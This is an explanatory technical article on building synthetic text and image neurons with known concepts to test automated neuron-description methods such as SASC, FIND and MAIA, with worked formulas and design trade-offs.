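# Synthetic Neurons with Known Concepts as a Test of Neuron Descriptions

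## What neuron descriptions claim and why a known answer is needed

A synthetic neuron is a small function that a researcher builds to behave like one unit of a neural network and to respond to a concept chosen in advance. Researchers use synthetic neurons to test methods that describe in words what the units of a real network do. These methods may rely on people, fixed algorithms or language models, but all of them are hard to check on a network that learned its behaviour from data, because nobody knows the correct descriptions. With a synthetic neuron, researchers can compare a method's description with the concept the neuron was built to respond to.

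A neural network is a long series of simple calculations whose settings are learned from examples, and a neuron is one unit in that series. To describe a neuron, one can ignore its inner arithmetic and treat it as a function that takes an input and returns a single number, the neuron's activation. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write this as *f*: *X* → ℝ, where *X* is the space of possible inputs, such as images. In an image network, one neuron often produces a grid of numbers, one per region of the picture, and researchers usually average the grid or take its maximum to get a single value. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, apply the same definition to any part of a network that returns one number per input, including weighted sums of neurons and the features of a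 sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits a layer's activations into more interpretable pieces).

Some inputs make a neuron's activation high and others leave it low. This pattern is the neuron's selectivity, which a neuron description describes in words, such as "responds to striped fur".

Saying that a neuron "responds to striped fur" implies both that its activation goes up for zebras and tigers and that it stays low for plain fur, bricks and striped shirts. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make both claims explicit in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They read a description as the claim that, for any input *q* in a test set, the neuron's activation is above zero if and only if *q* falls under the concept described. For example, the description "years between 2000 and 2003" covers too much if the neuron stays at zero on "2001", and too little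 if the neuron activates on "pizza".

Precision and recall each measure one of these failures. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the description. Oikarinen and colleagues give a simple example with six pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron for pets activates on the first three. The description "dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67, because it leaves out the cat, while "animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. Someone who looks only at the pictures that activate the neuron measures only recall, so they have no grounds for preferring "pet" to "animal".

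Such mistakes could do harm outside the laboratory. Yan and colleagues imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its users think one of its neurons responds to lung opacity, but the neuron responds to markings specific to a hospital. A clinician who believes the description will trust the prediction for a bad reason.

### Where descriptions come from

One family of description methods starts from a list of concepts and looks for the one whose presence best tracks the neuron's activation. *Network Dissection* (2017) does this with Broden, a collection of images labelled mostly pixel by pixel. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, the labels cover 1,197 classes, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. The procedure marks the regions where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and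 compares them with the regions that carry each label. The score is intersection over union, which is the area the two sets of regions share divided by the area they cover together. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), which reuses the procedure, counts a neuron as a detector for a concept if the score passes 0.04. That is a low bar, since nearly 96% of the combined area may lie outside the overlap. The procedure also can't return a concept that Broden lacks.

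*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) keeps the list of concepts but needs no labelled pixels. It uses CLIP, a model that turns images and phrases into comparable lists of numbers, to score how well each image matches each concept. It then records the neuron's activation on the same images and picks the concept whose scores most resemble the activations.

MILAN, the method of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), composes a phrase about the neuron's exemplars, here the image regions that activate it most, instead of picking a concept from a list. It was trained on MILANNOTATIONS, a set of human-written descriptions of such exemplars. According to *CoSy* (2024), MILAN searches for the phrase *s* with the highest weighted pointwise mutual information with the exemplars, in effect log *p*(*s* | exemplars) − λ log *p*(*s*). The second term penalises phrases that are likely for any images,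 and λ sets how heavily. MILAN is hard to apply to other tasks because it needs a hand-collected dataset.

For language models, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) added a scoring step in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a far smaller model. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the pipeline runs 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) through GPT-2 XL, then gives GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activation for a given neuron, along with the activation at each token. GPT-4 writes a short description. Then, as the simulator, it uses the description to predict the neuron's activations on unseen text. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which can be computed without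 knowing the correct description. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8 (Huang and colleagues say about 1,700), and that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

An interpretability agent is a language model that, unlike the methods above, chooses its own inputs. It runs them through the neuron, looks at the activations, revises its guess and tries again. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) includes a session in which GPT-4 starts with everyday words and gets 0.98 for "car" and almost nothing for "cat", "tree" or "house". It then tries other kinds of transport and gets 0.98 for "bus", 0.95 for "motorcycle", only 0.13 for "train", and close to zero for "boat", "airplane" and "helicopter". GPT-4 concludes that the function is selective for ground transportation vehicles. The hidden concept was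 "road transport", so the answer is close but, taken literally, also covers trains.

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave an agent tools to generate and edit images (by adding antelope horns to a horse, for instance) and see whether a neuron's activation changes. They note that the agent often begins by fetching the neuron's fifteen top exemplars, and still needs a person to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on small samples.

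Researchers still start from a handful of exemplars. In the pipeline of *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model writes one sentence based on at most five exemplars, and a model then checks that sentence against held-out positive samples and random negatives.

### No answer key

Suppose one of these methods returns "responds to striped fur" for a neuron in a trained image classifier. Checking this description requires already knowing what the neuron responds to, and training doesn't record that. The last layer is an exception, because each neuron there stands for a named class. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) compares descriptions with those class names, but it has to use a measure based on activations for the layer before, where neurons don't stand for named classes.

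Human descriptions can't replace a known answer if they are based on the same evidence as the descriptions being tested. *DeViL* (2023) reports that the annotators for MILANNOTATIONS saw each neuron's top 15 images, masked to show only the regions where the neuron fired. MILAN uses the same evidence, so its agreement with the annotators shows only that it describes those images roughly as people do. It doesn't show how the neuron responds to other images, which neither MILAN nor the annotators examined.

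Experts with more time and better tools probably do better, but their explanations can't be assumed correct either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with published ones. Most were explanations of attention heads, which are larger than single neurons and carry information from one token to another in a language model. Earlier researchers had described one of these heads as a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that did not repeat the published label would have lost marks, even though it would arguably have been right.

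Using a language model to do the marking creates a different problem, because two models that learned from much the same text are weak checks on each other. If both misread a phrase in the same way, the error will look like agreement. The agent in that study ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which could list from memory the components and roles in one well-known published analysis, and the judge, GPT-5, showed signs of recalling it too. Memory did not fully explain the agent's accuracy, however, which fell when Haklay and colleagues scrambled most of its experimental results.

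A predictive score avoids part of this because it compares the description with real activations rather than with anyone's opinion, but it depends heavily on which inputs are used. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001", so half of the description is false. The score uses ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random, and can reveal the mistake only if at least one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If *n*% of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *n*%)⁵, or about 5*n*%, which is tiny for any large body of text. The false description will therefore nearly always get a perfect score.

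Huang and colleagues found both kinds of error in practice. They sampled 300 of the GPT-4 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on sentences written or chosen to expose these errors. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. Two years later, *Circuit Insights* (2025) also argued that scores from simulated activations take little compute but miss many of the ways a description can be wrong.

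Low scores are also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of 2023 partly to failures of the method and partly to neurons that have no simple function. OpenAI notes that such a neuron may be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts, or may respond to a single concept that people have no word for. If a description of a learned neuron scores 0.2, nobody can tell whether the method failed or the neuron has no simple function.

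### Deciding the answer first

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a concept first and then building a neuron that responds only to it. They ask the description method to describe the neuron without showing it the concept, then compare the result with the ground-truth label, the text that states the concept. Because the neuron was built to match that label, a short correct description certainly exists, so a different answer can't be blamed on the neuron being hard to describe.

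The argument depends on the test neuron behaving as its builder intended, and on whoever compares the two texts being able to tell a match from a near miss like "ground transportation". It does not settle whether learned neurons have a single correct description.

For example, a tester might build a neuron with the label "stripes" and run it on a collection of mostly wildlife photographs. The fifteen top exemplars are nine zebras, four tigers and two tabby cats. Given these, a description method returns "striped fur", which fits all fifteen, but "four-legged animals" would fit them too.

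| Photograph | Activation | Fits "stripes" (hidden label) | Fits "striped fur" | Fits "four-legged animals" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.97 | yes | yes | yes |
| Tiger | 0.94 | yes | yes | yes |
| Brown bear | 0.02 | no | no | yes |
| Striped shirt | 0.90 | yes | no | no |
| Plain shirt | 0.01 | no | no | no |

A few random photographs are enough to rule out "four-legged animals", since the collection is full of plain brown ones. "Striped fur" is harder to rule out this way. If one photograph in a thousand shows a striped shirt, a random draw of five will include one only about once in 200 tries. Otherwise, "striped fur" still looks perfect. But a tester who knows the correct label is "stripes" can see that "striped fur" is too narrow and confirm it with a picture of a striped shirt.

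With a learned neuron, someone would first have to think of testing striped shirts. Even then, a high activation would be hard to interpret, because the neuron might respond to stripes in general, or it might be polysemantic and respond to both striped fur and clothing. Testing a plain shirt could rule out clothing, but flags, awnings and pedestrian crossings would still need testing, and the tester could never be sure the list was complete. A synthetic neuron's label removes this uncertainty because it specifies the concept the neuron responds to.

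The first tests with known answers were very small. In 2023 Bills and colleagues made 19 neuron puzzles, handcrafted activation patterns that each have a known explanation. When Lee and colleagues used them to compare ways of prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the differences were only marginally significant because there were so few puzzles. The same year Singh, Hsu and colleagues tested their own description method on 54 text modules, functions that return a number for a piece of text, which they built from known key phrases, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. Schwettmann and colleagues considered both sets tiny and built FIND, a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions, 200 of which imitate neurons selective for one or two concepts. In 2024 Rott Shaham and colleagues moved to images, taking the labels for their synthetic neurons from MILANNOTATIONS. Even if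 an annotation is wrong about the neuron it came from, it is correct for a synthetic neuron built to match it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) applied the approach to whole simulated classifiers, where the agent has to find out which visual attribute a classifier relies on.

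## Building text neurons with a known concept

The text neurons that researchers built in 2023 differ mainly in where their activations come from. Bills and colleagues wrote every activation by hand. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, computed activations from the distance between two pieces of text. Schwettmann and colleagues asked a language model a yes-or-no question and measured how strongly its answer leaned towards "yes".

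### Activations written by hand

A neuron puzzle is a written exercise rather than a working neuron. It contains a ground-truth label, some sentences, and an activation for each token, which is zero unless the puzzle's author entered another number. It also contains several false explanations, so a tester can check whether a scoring method ranks the true one highest. According to the project's credits, Henk Tillman made the puzzles based on William Saunders's idea, and Rajan Troll provided a human baseline.

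Lee and colleagues give three of the labels in full. One neuron responds to a word that replaces the usual one in a common idiom. Another responds only to years that are historically wrong. The third responds to language about stopping or preventing something, but only when the sentence negates it.

For the label about years, a puzzle might include the sentence "The Second World War ended in 1952", with a high activation on "1952" and zero everywhere else. If the sentence gave the correct year, "1945", that token would also get zero. Someone who looked only at the active tokens would see a list of years and might write "years". To get the label right, they would also need to read the rest of the sentence and know some history.

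The label about stopping describes a conditional neuron, which responds to one concept only when another is also present. The label may be based on a real case, since Leo Gao is credited with discovering a "don't stop" neuron during the project.

A builder who writes activations by hand can use any rule that a person can apply, and can control exactly what evidence the description method gets. But no function computes the activations, so an interpretability agent can't get one for a new sentence such as "she refused to quit". Puzzles therefore suit methods that read a fixed set of exemplars, and they can't test an agent's choice of experiments.

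A fixed set of sentences can also fit more than one description. If all the wrong years in a puzzle happened to fall in the twentieth century, "wrong twentieth-century dates" would fit the evidence as well as the label does, and there would be no more sentences to distinguish them. The builder has to anticipate such alternatives and add a sentence that rules out each one. This is slow, which is probably part of why there are only 19 puzzles.

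### Activations from distances

Singh and colleagues needed neurons that would accept any text, because nobody could write in advance all the activations their description method uses. The method, SASC (short for Summarize and Score), runs thousands of short phrases through a neuron and has a language model summarise the ones with the highest activations. It then generates new text to fit each candidate summary and checks whether the neuron responds.

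They built the neurons with Instructor, an embedding model. Such a model turns a text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The builder chooses a key phrase *k* as the label. For any input *x*, the neuron returns the negative Euclidean distance between the two embeddings:

*f*(*x*) = −‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*k*)‖ = −√( Σᵢ (*e*ᵢ(*x*) − *e*ᵢ(*k*))² )

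Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the key phrase is "math", which is one of the 54 labels, and its embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Let "solving equations" have the embedding (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) and "a rainy afternoon" have (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then:

- *f*("solving equations") = −√(0.12² + 0.16² + 0.6²) = −√0.40 ≈ −0.63
- *f*("a rainy afternoon") = −√(0.6² + 0.2² + 0.8²) = −√1.04 ≈ −1.02

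The phrase about equations gets the higher activation because −0.63 is closer to zero. Huang and colleagues count a neuron as active when its activation is above zero, so this neuron would never count as active, because its activations are never positive. A tester has to choose a cut-off or use only the ranking of inputs.

The distance from "math" to itself is zero, so an agent that happens to enter this key phrase sees an activation of zero, the highest the formula can return. An agent that knew how the neuron worked could confirm the key phrase by guessing until it saw a zero, which it could not do with a learned neuron. A builder may want to prevent this by capping the activation, so that every phrase within a certain distance of the key phrase gets the same top value.

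The embedding mostly measures what a text is about, but some of the labels depend on more than topic. Singh and colleagues started from 54 existing collections of text, each with a short explanation of what its texts have in common, and reduced each explanation to a key phrase. "Is related to math and science" became "science", which keeps most of the meaning. "Asks about a location" became "location", which omits that the text asks about it. "Is ungrammatical" became "ungrammatical", but the embedding of an ungrammatical sentence such as "Him go store yesterday" is probably closer to that of "shopping" than to that of "ungrammatical". Singh and colleagues accept that some of the wrong answers in their test may come from neurons that represent their labels imperfectly.

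Four key phrases also appear twice. One collection contains texts that support Hillary Clinton and another contains texts against her, but both neurons have the key phrase "Hillary". The collections for and against environmentalism also share a key phrase, two collections have the key phrase "health", and two have "computers". Since the key phrase fully determines a neuron's function, the 54 neurons have only 50 different functions. The two neurons in a pair differ only in the phrases that the description method is given to run through them.

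In the default setting, SASC takes those three-word phrases from the neuron's own collection, so some are certain to be relevant. In a harder setting, Singh and colleagues take them from a randomly chosen collection among the 54. A neuron for "physics" might then get only phrases from film reviews, and its top exemplars would be whichever of those came closest to physics. The neuron is the same in both settings, but the harder one gives a description method much less relevant text to work from.

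A third setting adds random noise to the activations, drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the activations. With independent noise on each reading, a phrase whose true activation is two standard deviations above the average would have a higher reading than an average phrase only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Singh and colleagues add the noise only while SASC is collecting phrases to summarise, so the later step that chooses between candidate summaries still uses clean activations.

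### Activations from a yes-or-no question

FIND's 200 concept neurons run on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023. For each neuron, Schwettmann and colleagues instruct Vicuna to answer 1 if an input is related to a given concept and 0 otherwise. They take the activation from the numbers Vicuna computes to produce its answer, because the answer itself would give only two values.

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write. It turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total, so that token *i* with logit *l*ᵢ gets

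P(*i*) = *e*^(*l*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*l*ⱼ)

Only the tokens "1" and "0" matter here. The activation is the share of their combined probability that goes to "1":

*s* = *p*₁ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁)

The sum over all tokens appears in both *p*₀ and *p*₁, so it cancels out:

*s* = *e*^(*l*₁) / (*e*^(*l*₀) + *e*^(*l*₁)) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*l*₁ − *l*₀))

The activation therefore depends only on the gap between the two logits, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it. If "1" has a logit of 12 and "0" has a logit of 9, the gap is 3 and *s* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻³) ≈ 0.95. Swapping the logits gives about 0.05, and equal logits give exactly 0.5.

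The value *s* measures how strongly Vicuna leans towards "yes", not the degree to which a word belongs to a concept. For example, the neuron for "road transport" returns 0.41 for "bicycle", which means that Vicuna leans slightly towards "no" when asked whether "bicycle" is related to road transport.

The 140 single concepts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They include "chess", "lighthouses" and "the New York Times", along with a few that hardly anyone would guess, such as "the relationship of an element to its class". Some concepts overlap. "Transport", "road transport", "rail transport", "air transport" and "cycling" are all separate labels, so a description that is right for one neuron can be nearly right for another.

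Another 60 neurons imitate polysemantic ones. Schwettmann and colleagues sample two concepts, such as "time and duration" and "winter sports", and instruct Vicuna to answer 1 if the input is related to either. Random sampling usually gives unrelated concepts, but it could pair "tennis" with "racket sports". One short phrase would then cover both, and the neuron would hardly be polysemantic.

This recipe makes it easy to build a new neuron, since only the phrase in the prompt has to change. The drawback is that the neuron's behavior depends on what Vicuna has learned about the phrase. Schwettmann and colleagues warn that such neurons may reflect biases in the model, for instance if men score higher than women on "mathematics". The label would not reveal such a bias. The neuron also depends on one version of one model. Replacing Vicuna with a newer model produces a different neuron with the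 same label, so results from the two may not be comparable.

FIND also includes 75 relation functions. They return a word instead of a number, so they aren't neurons in the sense used here, but they are a useful model for building in exceptions. Schwettmann and colleagues took 25 factual relations, such as country to capital, and made two more versions of each that fail on a small region of the inputs. In one version, "Germany" gives "Berlin" but any country in Asia gives "undefined". In another, the exception is South America. A complete description has to state both the rule and the exception.

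The number of countries in the region largely determines how hard the exception is to find. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so an agent that tried five countries at random would pick at least one South American country about 27% of the time (1 − (183/195)⁵ ≈ 0.27). For Asia, which has nearly fifty countries, the chance is about 76%.

The rest of FIND, 1,000 numeric functions and 1,000 string functions, has little to do with concepts. The numeric functions are mostly simple formulas such as *ax* + *b*, some with added noise or with random values on part of their range. The string functions edit text. For example, one replaces the last letter of a word with the next letter of the alphabet and then reverses the word, which turns "apple" into "flppa".

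### The road transport session

In the published session with the "road transport" neuron, Schwettmann and colleagues tell GPT-4 that the neuron takes words, that values closer to 1 mean a stronger association with some concept, and that there may be more than one concept. They also encourage it to try a wide variety of words. GPT-4 then makes four calls.

| Call | Activations | What the agent concludes |
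|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.9777; dog 0.0013; tree 0.0013; house 0.0007; cat 0.0006; fish 0.0003 | Nothing yet; more words needed |
| 2 | bicycle 0.4149; airplane 0.0014; love 0.0005; hate 0.0005; sadness 0.0004; happiness 0.0003 | Something to do with transportation |
| 3 | bus 0.9763; train 0.1294; running 0.0018; walking 0.0008; boat 0.0004; lion 0.0004; swimming 0.0002; television 0.0002 | Ground transportation, specifically vehicles |
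| 4 | motorcycle 0.9519; scooter 0.5351; submarine 0.0012; helicopter 0.0011; spaceship also low | Final answer: ground transportation vehicles |

Solving the formula above for the logit gap gives *l*₁ − *l*₀ = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which is about 3.8 for "car", −0.3 for "bicycle", −1.9 for "train" and −7.8 for "boat". Vicuna's answer is nearly even for "bicycle", leans toward no for "train" and is a strong no for "boat". The activation for "train" is more than 300 times that for "boat", even though both are low. The agent never follows up on "train" or "bicycle", and its final description mentions neither.

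Apart from the problem with trains, the description may be too narrow. The label is "road transport", but the agent tried only vehicles and ways of moving, not "motorway", "traffic light" or "toll". If Vicuna classifies those as related to road transport, as seems likely, the word "vehicles" in the final answer is also wrong.

The agent also did not look for a second concept after finding the first. None of the 25 words has anything to do with chess, so if the neuron had combined "road transport" with "chess", the activations would probably have looked much the same and the agent would have given the same answer.

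The agent also had some luck at the start, because "car" was among the first six words and gave it something to follow. Schwettmann and colleagues observe that language models tend to begin with simple words like these, which give no information about a neuron for something as specific as "arachnids and arachnology". A builder who picks mostly everyday concepts will therefore make an agent's search look better than it is.

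### Choices for the builder

A builder must decide early whether the neuron will take single words or whole passages. Words are easier to control, and FIND uses them for all 200 of its neurons. But in a language model, a neuron's activation on a token also depends on the text before it, and a single word can't express a concept like negated stopping. Passages can, but the builder must then decide how many activations to return. The puzzles have one per token, as a learned neuron does. Singh and colleagues return one per text, and note that anyone applying their method to a learned neuron must first combine its activations, for instance by averaging.

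Averaging activations over a text can hide a concept that appears only briefly. If a 200-word recipe mentions a bus once, with an activation of 1 on that word and 0 on the others, the average is 0.005 and the maximum is 1. A neuron for "road transport" that averages will barely activate on the recipe, while one that takes the maximum will activate as strongly as on a bus timetable. Either method can be reasonable, but the label should match the method. "Texts about road transport" fits the average better, and "texts that mention road transport" fits the maximum.

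The output can be graded or binary. Graded activations carry more information and look more like those of a learned neuron, but the builder has to choose a cut-off for what counts as a response. In the road transport session, a cut-off of 0.5 means that the neuron responds to cars, buses, motorcycles and scooters but not to bicycles or trains, so "ground transportation vehicles" is too broad. With a cut-off of 0.1, it also responds to bicycles and trains, and the description is correct for every word the agent tried. If the builder sets the cut-off only after seeing the descriptions, the test result depends partly on the builder's preference.

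A test suite with only single-concept neurons and unrelated distractors would miss two problems reported in work on real networks. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a description method for language models, argues that methods which make a single pass over a neuron's activations struggle when the neuron responds to several concepts. It instead sorts the activations into groups and refines a description of each. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports a similar problem with descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and adds that they tend to be too broad. It tests the descriptions on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature.

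Joining two concepts with "or", as FIND does, also makes a fairly easy test, because words from either concept can reach the top of the scale. A builder can make the second concept harder to find by weakening it. If *s*_A and *s*_B are the activations of two single-concept neurons, the combined neuron can return the larger of *s*_A and 0.6 × *s*_B. Words that fit only the second concept then score at most 0.6. If the collection contains enough good examples of the first concept, they fill all the top places, and a method that uses only top exemplars cannot find the second.

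A builder who adds noise has to decide whether a repeated input gets a new random error each time or always the same one. New errors average out over repeated measurements. At the noise level that Singh and colleagues used, 36 repetitions would reduce the standard deviation of the error from three times that of the activations to half of it, since 3/√36 = 0.5. An agent can therefore reduce the error by repeating its measurements, and for FIND's numeric functions Schwettmann and colleagues tell the agent that it may run the same input several times. If the error is fixed for each input, repetition doesn't help and the agent has to try similar inputs instead. Fixed errors also resemble a learned neuron more closely, since it normally returns the same activation for the same text but may have quirks that no short description covers.

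Exceptions are the easiest feature to add, but also the easiest to get wrong. For "road transport except public transport", a builder could add a sentence to Vicuna's prompt, as in the relation functions, or combine two neurons as *s*_A × (1 − *s*_B). Suppose "bus" scores 0.98 on road transport and 0.95 on public transport, while "car" scores 0.98 and 0.02. The combined neuron returns 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for "bus" and 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96 for "car". The builder must also add the exception to the ground-truth label. Otherwise, a method will lose marks for correctly reporting that the neuron excludes buses.

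## Building image neurons with a known concept

A synthetic neuron for images has to recognise its concept in the pixels of any picture a description method sends it. Rott Shaham and colleagues used an existing object detector for this instead of training a network. The detector accepts written prompts, so a builder can make a new neuron by typing a new label, much as in FIND. A year later, *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* used the same detector to build simulated classifiers with a hidden preference, such as a bus classifier that favours red buses.

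### From a label to an activation

The detector, Grounding DINO, takes a picture and a text and draws boxes around the parts of the picture that match the text. Older detectors could find only the categories they had learned in training, but Grounding DINO also accepts names outside any fixed list. The neuron computes its output in four steps:

1. Grounding DINO compares the picture with the ground-truth label and proposes boxes, each with a similarity score.
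2. Two thresholds remove weak matches. Rott Shaham and colleagues use the detector's recommended defaults, 0.3 for boxes and 0.25 for text.
3. A second model, SAM (short for Segment Anything Model), traces the outline of the object in each remaining box. This gives a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object.
4. The neuron merges the masks and widens them slightly. It returns the picture with the masked region highlighted, and the similarity score as its activation.

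For instance, the "frog" neuron might get two boxes for a photograph of a frog, one around the frog with a score of 0.82 and one around a green stone with a score of 0.12. The second score is below the threshold, so SAM outlines only the frog and the activation is 0.82.

Grounding DINO scores each box against every word of the prompt. The box threshold applies to the highest-scoring word, while the text threshold determines which words count as describing the box. For a one-word label, the text threshold has no effect, because any score above the box threshold of 0.3 is also above the text threshold of 0.25. It can matter for a label like "car window". If the window of a house scores 0.5 for "window" and 0.05 for "car", its box passes the box threshold on "window" alone. Unless the builder also requires "car" to pass the text threshold, the "car window" neuron will respond to houses.

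The box threshold leaves a gap in the neuron's activations. A half-hidden dog that scores 0.31 gets an activation of 0.31, but one that scores 0.29 gets no box, so the natural value to return is zero. In the road transport session, the neuron returned 0.13 for "train", a faint sign that trains lay near the edge of the concept. An image neuron built this way would return zero for a similar near miss, so an agent couldn't tell it from an irrelevant picture.

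Rott Shaham and colleagues describe the activation as the probability that the concept is present, but it is safer to read it as the detector's confidence. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80% of boxes with that score are correct. The score also does not measure how much of the picture the concept fills, so one small, sharp dog can get a higher activation than ten blurred ones. If the detector finds several dogs, a sensible choice is to return the highest score, because the agent's tools report the maximum activation over the picture for a learned neuron.

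Synthetic neurons return a highlighted region, as learned neurons do, so that Rott Shaham and colleagues' agent, MAIA, can use the same tools on both. A learned neuron's grid of activations is much coarser than the picture, so its highlighted regions have loose edges, and widening the masks imitates this. The imitation is imperfect because a learned neuron for dogs may respond mainly to snouts, whereas SAM outlines the whole dog. Given the label "stripes", SAM will probably outline the zebra rather than the individual stripes, and a method that describes what is inside the mask may well answer "zebras".

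Rott Shaham and colleagues choose the synthetic neuron's exemplars by taking the 15 pictures with the highest activations from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web. For learned neurons, MAIA's exemplars come from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification. This difference in pictures matters when comparing a method's results on synthetic and learned neurons.

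Finding exemplars is probably the slowest step. At a tenth of a second per picture, checking three million pictures for one label takes about three and a half days, so a builder may prefer to search a sample. A neuron that combines two concepts can reuse the scores already computed for each. Memory is less of a problem. According to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance*, SAM needs about 7 GB and Grounding DINO about 0.45 GB, so together they fit easily on a single graphics card.

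### Three kinds of neuron

The concepts come from MILANNOTATIONS, whose 60,000 or so annotations cover neurons in seven vision models. Rott Shaham and colleagues checked by hand that the detector could find each one. The neurons are of three kinds, and the full list in their appendix has these numbers of each:

| Kind | Number listed | When it responds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | 45 | The concept is present | stripes; frog; blue; text |
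| Polysemantic | 24 | At least one of two concepts is present | truck or train; firework or whisker |
| Conditional | 19 | The first concept is present and so is the second | dog, only with a leash; grass, only with a dog |

The list has 88 neurons, but the paper gives the total as 85. The paper's main example of a polysemantic neuron, "trains OR instruments", isn't on the list, although "truck, train" and "dog, instrument" are. The code that Rott Shaham and colleagues released numbers the neurons separately under "mono", "or" and "and". Anyone who reuses the neurons should report which ones they ran, by category and number, since "all the synthetic neurons" could mean 85 or 88.

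Almost all the labels are single words or pairs of single words, and some are ambiguous. "Orange" can mean a fruit or a colour, "light" a lamp or brightness, and "jigsaw" a puzzle or a saw. Which pictures activate the neuron depends on how Grounding DINO treats the word. If the "orange" neuron responds to the fruit, a description method that outputs "citrus fruit" is nearly right, but a judge who takes the label to mean the colour will mark it wrong. A builder can keep the short word as the prompt, check which pictures activate the neuron, and write a longer ground-truth label for the judge.

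Some of the polysemantic neurons join related concepts, as FIND's random pairs occasionally could. At least six of the 24 pairs are closely related: "bird, dog" and "dog, horse" are animals, "blue, yellow" and "red, purple" are colours, "truck, train" are vehicles and "hand, ear" are parts of the body. A method that describes the "truck, train" neuron as "land vehicles" is slightly wrong, because the phrase also covers cars, which the neuron should not respond to. The method could not make that error on "firework, whisker", because no ordinary phrase covers both. Averaging the results for the two neurons would hide this difference.

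The list also relies heavily on "dog", which appears in 8 of the 88 neurons (one monosemantic, five polysemantic and two conditional). Being unusually good or bad at recognising dogs will therefore affect a method's average score more than the number of neurons suggests.

### When a picture contains both concepts

When both of a polysemantic neuron's concepts appear in a picture, Rott Shaham and colleagues merge the two masks and return the mean of the two activations. The table compares this rule with returning the larger activation, using invented scores for a neuron labeled "truck or train".

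| Picture | Truck | Train | Mean of those present | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck alone | 0.80 | not found | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Train alone | not found | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Truck and train | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Truck with a distant train | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

When the scores are averaged, adding a train to the picture of a truck lowers the activation from 0.80 to 0.60, even though the label includes both. This happens whenever the two scores differ, because their mean is below the higher one. The drop is largest when the second object barely passes the threshold. A distant train that scores 0.29 doesn't change the activation, but one that scores 0.32 lowers it to 0.56.

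This could mislead an interpretability agent that edits pictures. The agent might start with a truck, add a train, see the activation fall and conclude that trains suppress the neuron. Although adding the train does lower the activation in that picture, the conclusion would be wrong about the neuron's label. The rule also keeps many pictures with both concepts out of the top exemplars, because a picture with only the higher-scoring concept produces a higher activation.

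The label "truck or train" correctly describes when the neuron responds but not how strongly. A builder can add that the response is usually weaker when both are present, but few judges would expect a description to mention that. Returning the larger activation is simpler and makes the short label accurate. The choice matters more for concepts that often appear in the same picture, such as people and buildings, than for concepts that rarely do, such as fireworks and whiskers.

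Even with the larger activation, one concept can fill all 15 exemplars, as can happen in a text neuron whose second concept is weaker. Before the test, a builder can count the exemplars that show each concept and replace some if necessary.

The conditional neuron "dog, leash" responds only if both are present, and it returns the mask and activation for the dog alone. If the dog scores 0.8 and the leash 0.4, the activation is 0.8. It stays at 0.8 if the leash scores 0.31, but the neuron doesn't respond if the leash scores 0.29. A "leash, dog" neuron would respond to the same pictures, but it would highlight the leash and, with the first pair of scores, return 0.4.

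Since the highlighted region never includes the leash as such, a method that describes only this region will output "dogs". The method can't correct this from the exemplars alone, because every picture that activates the neuron contains a leash. It would need a picture of a dog without a leash to learn that the leash is necessary. An agent can generate such a picture, but it might not try this test.

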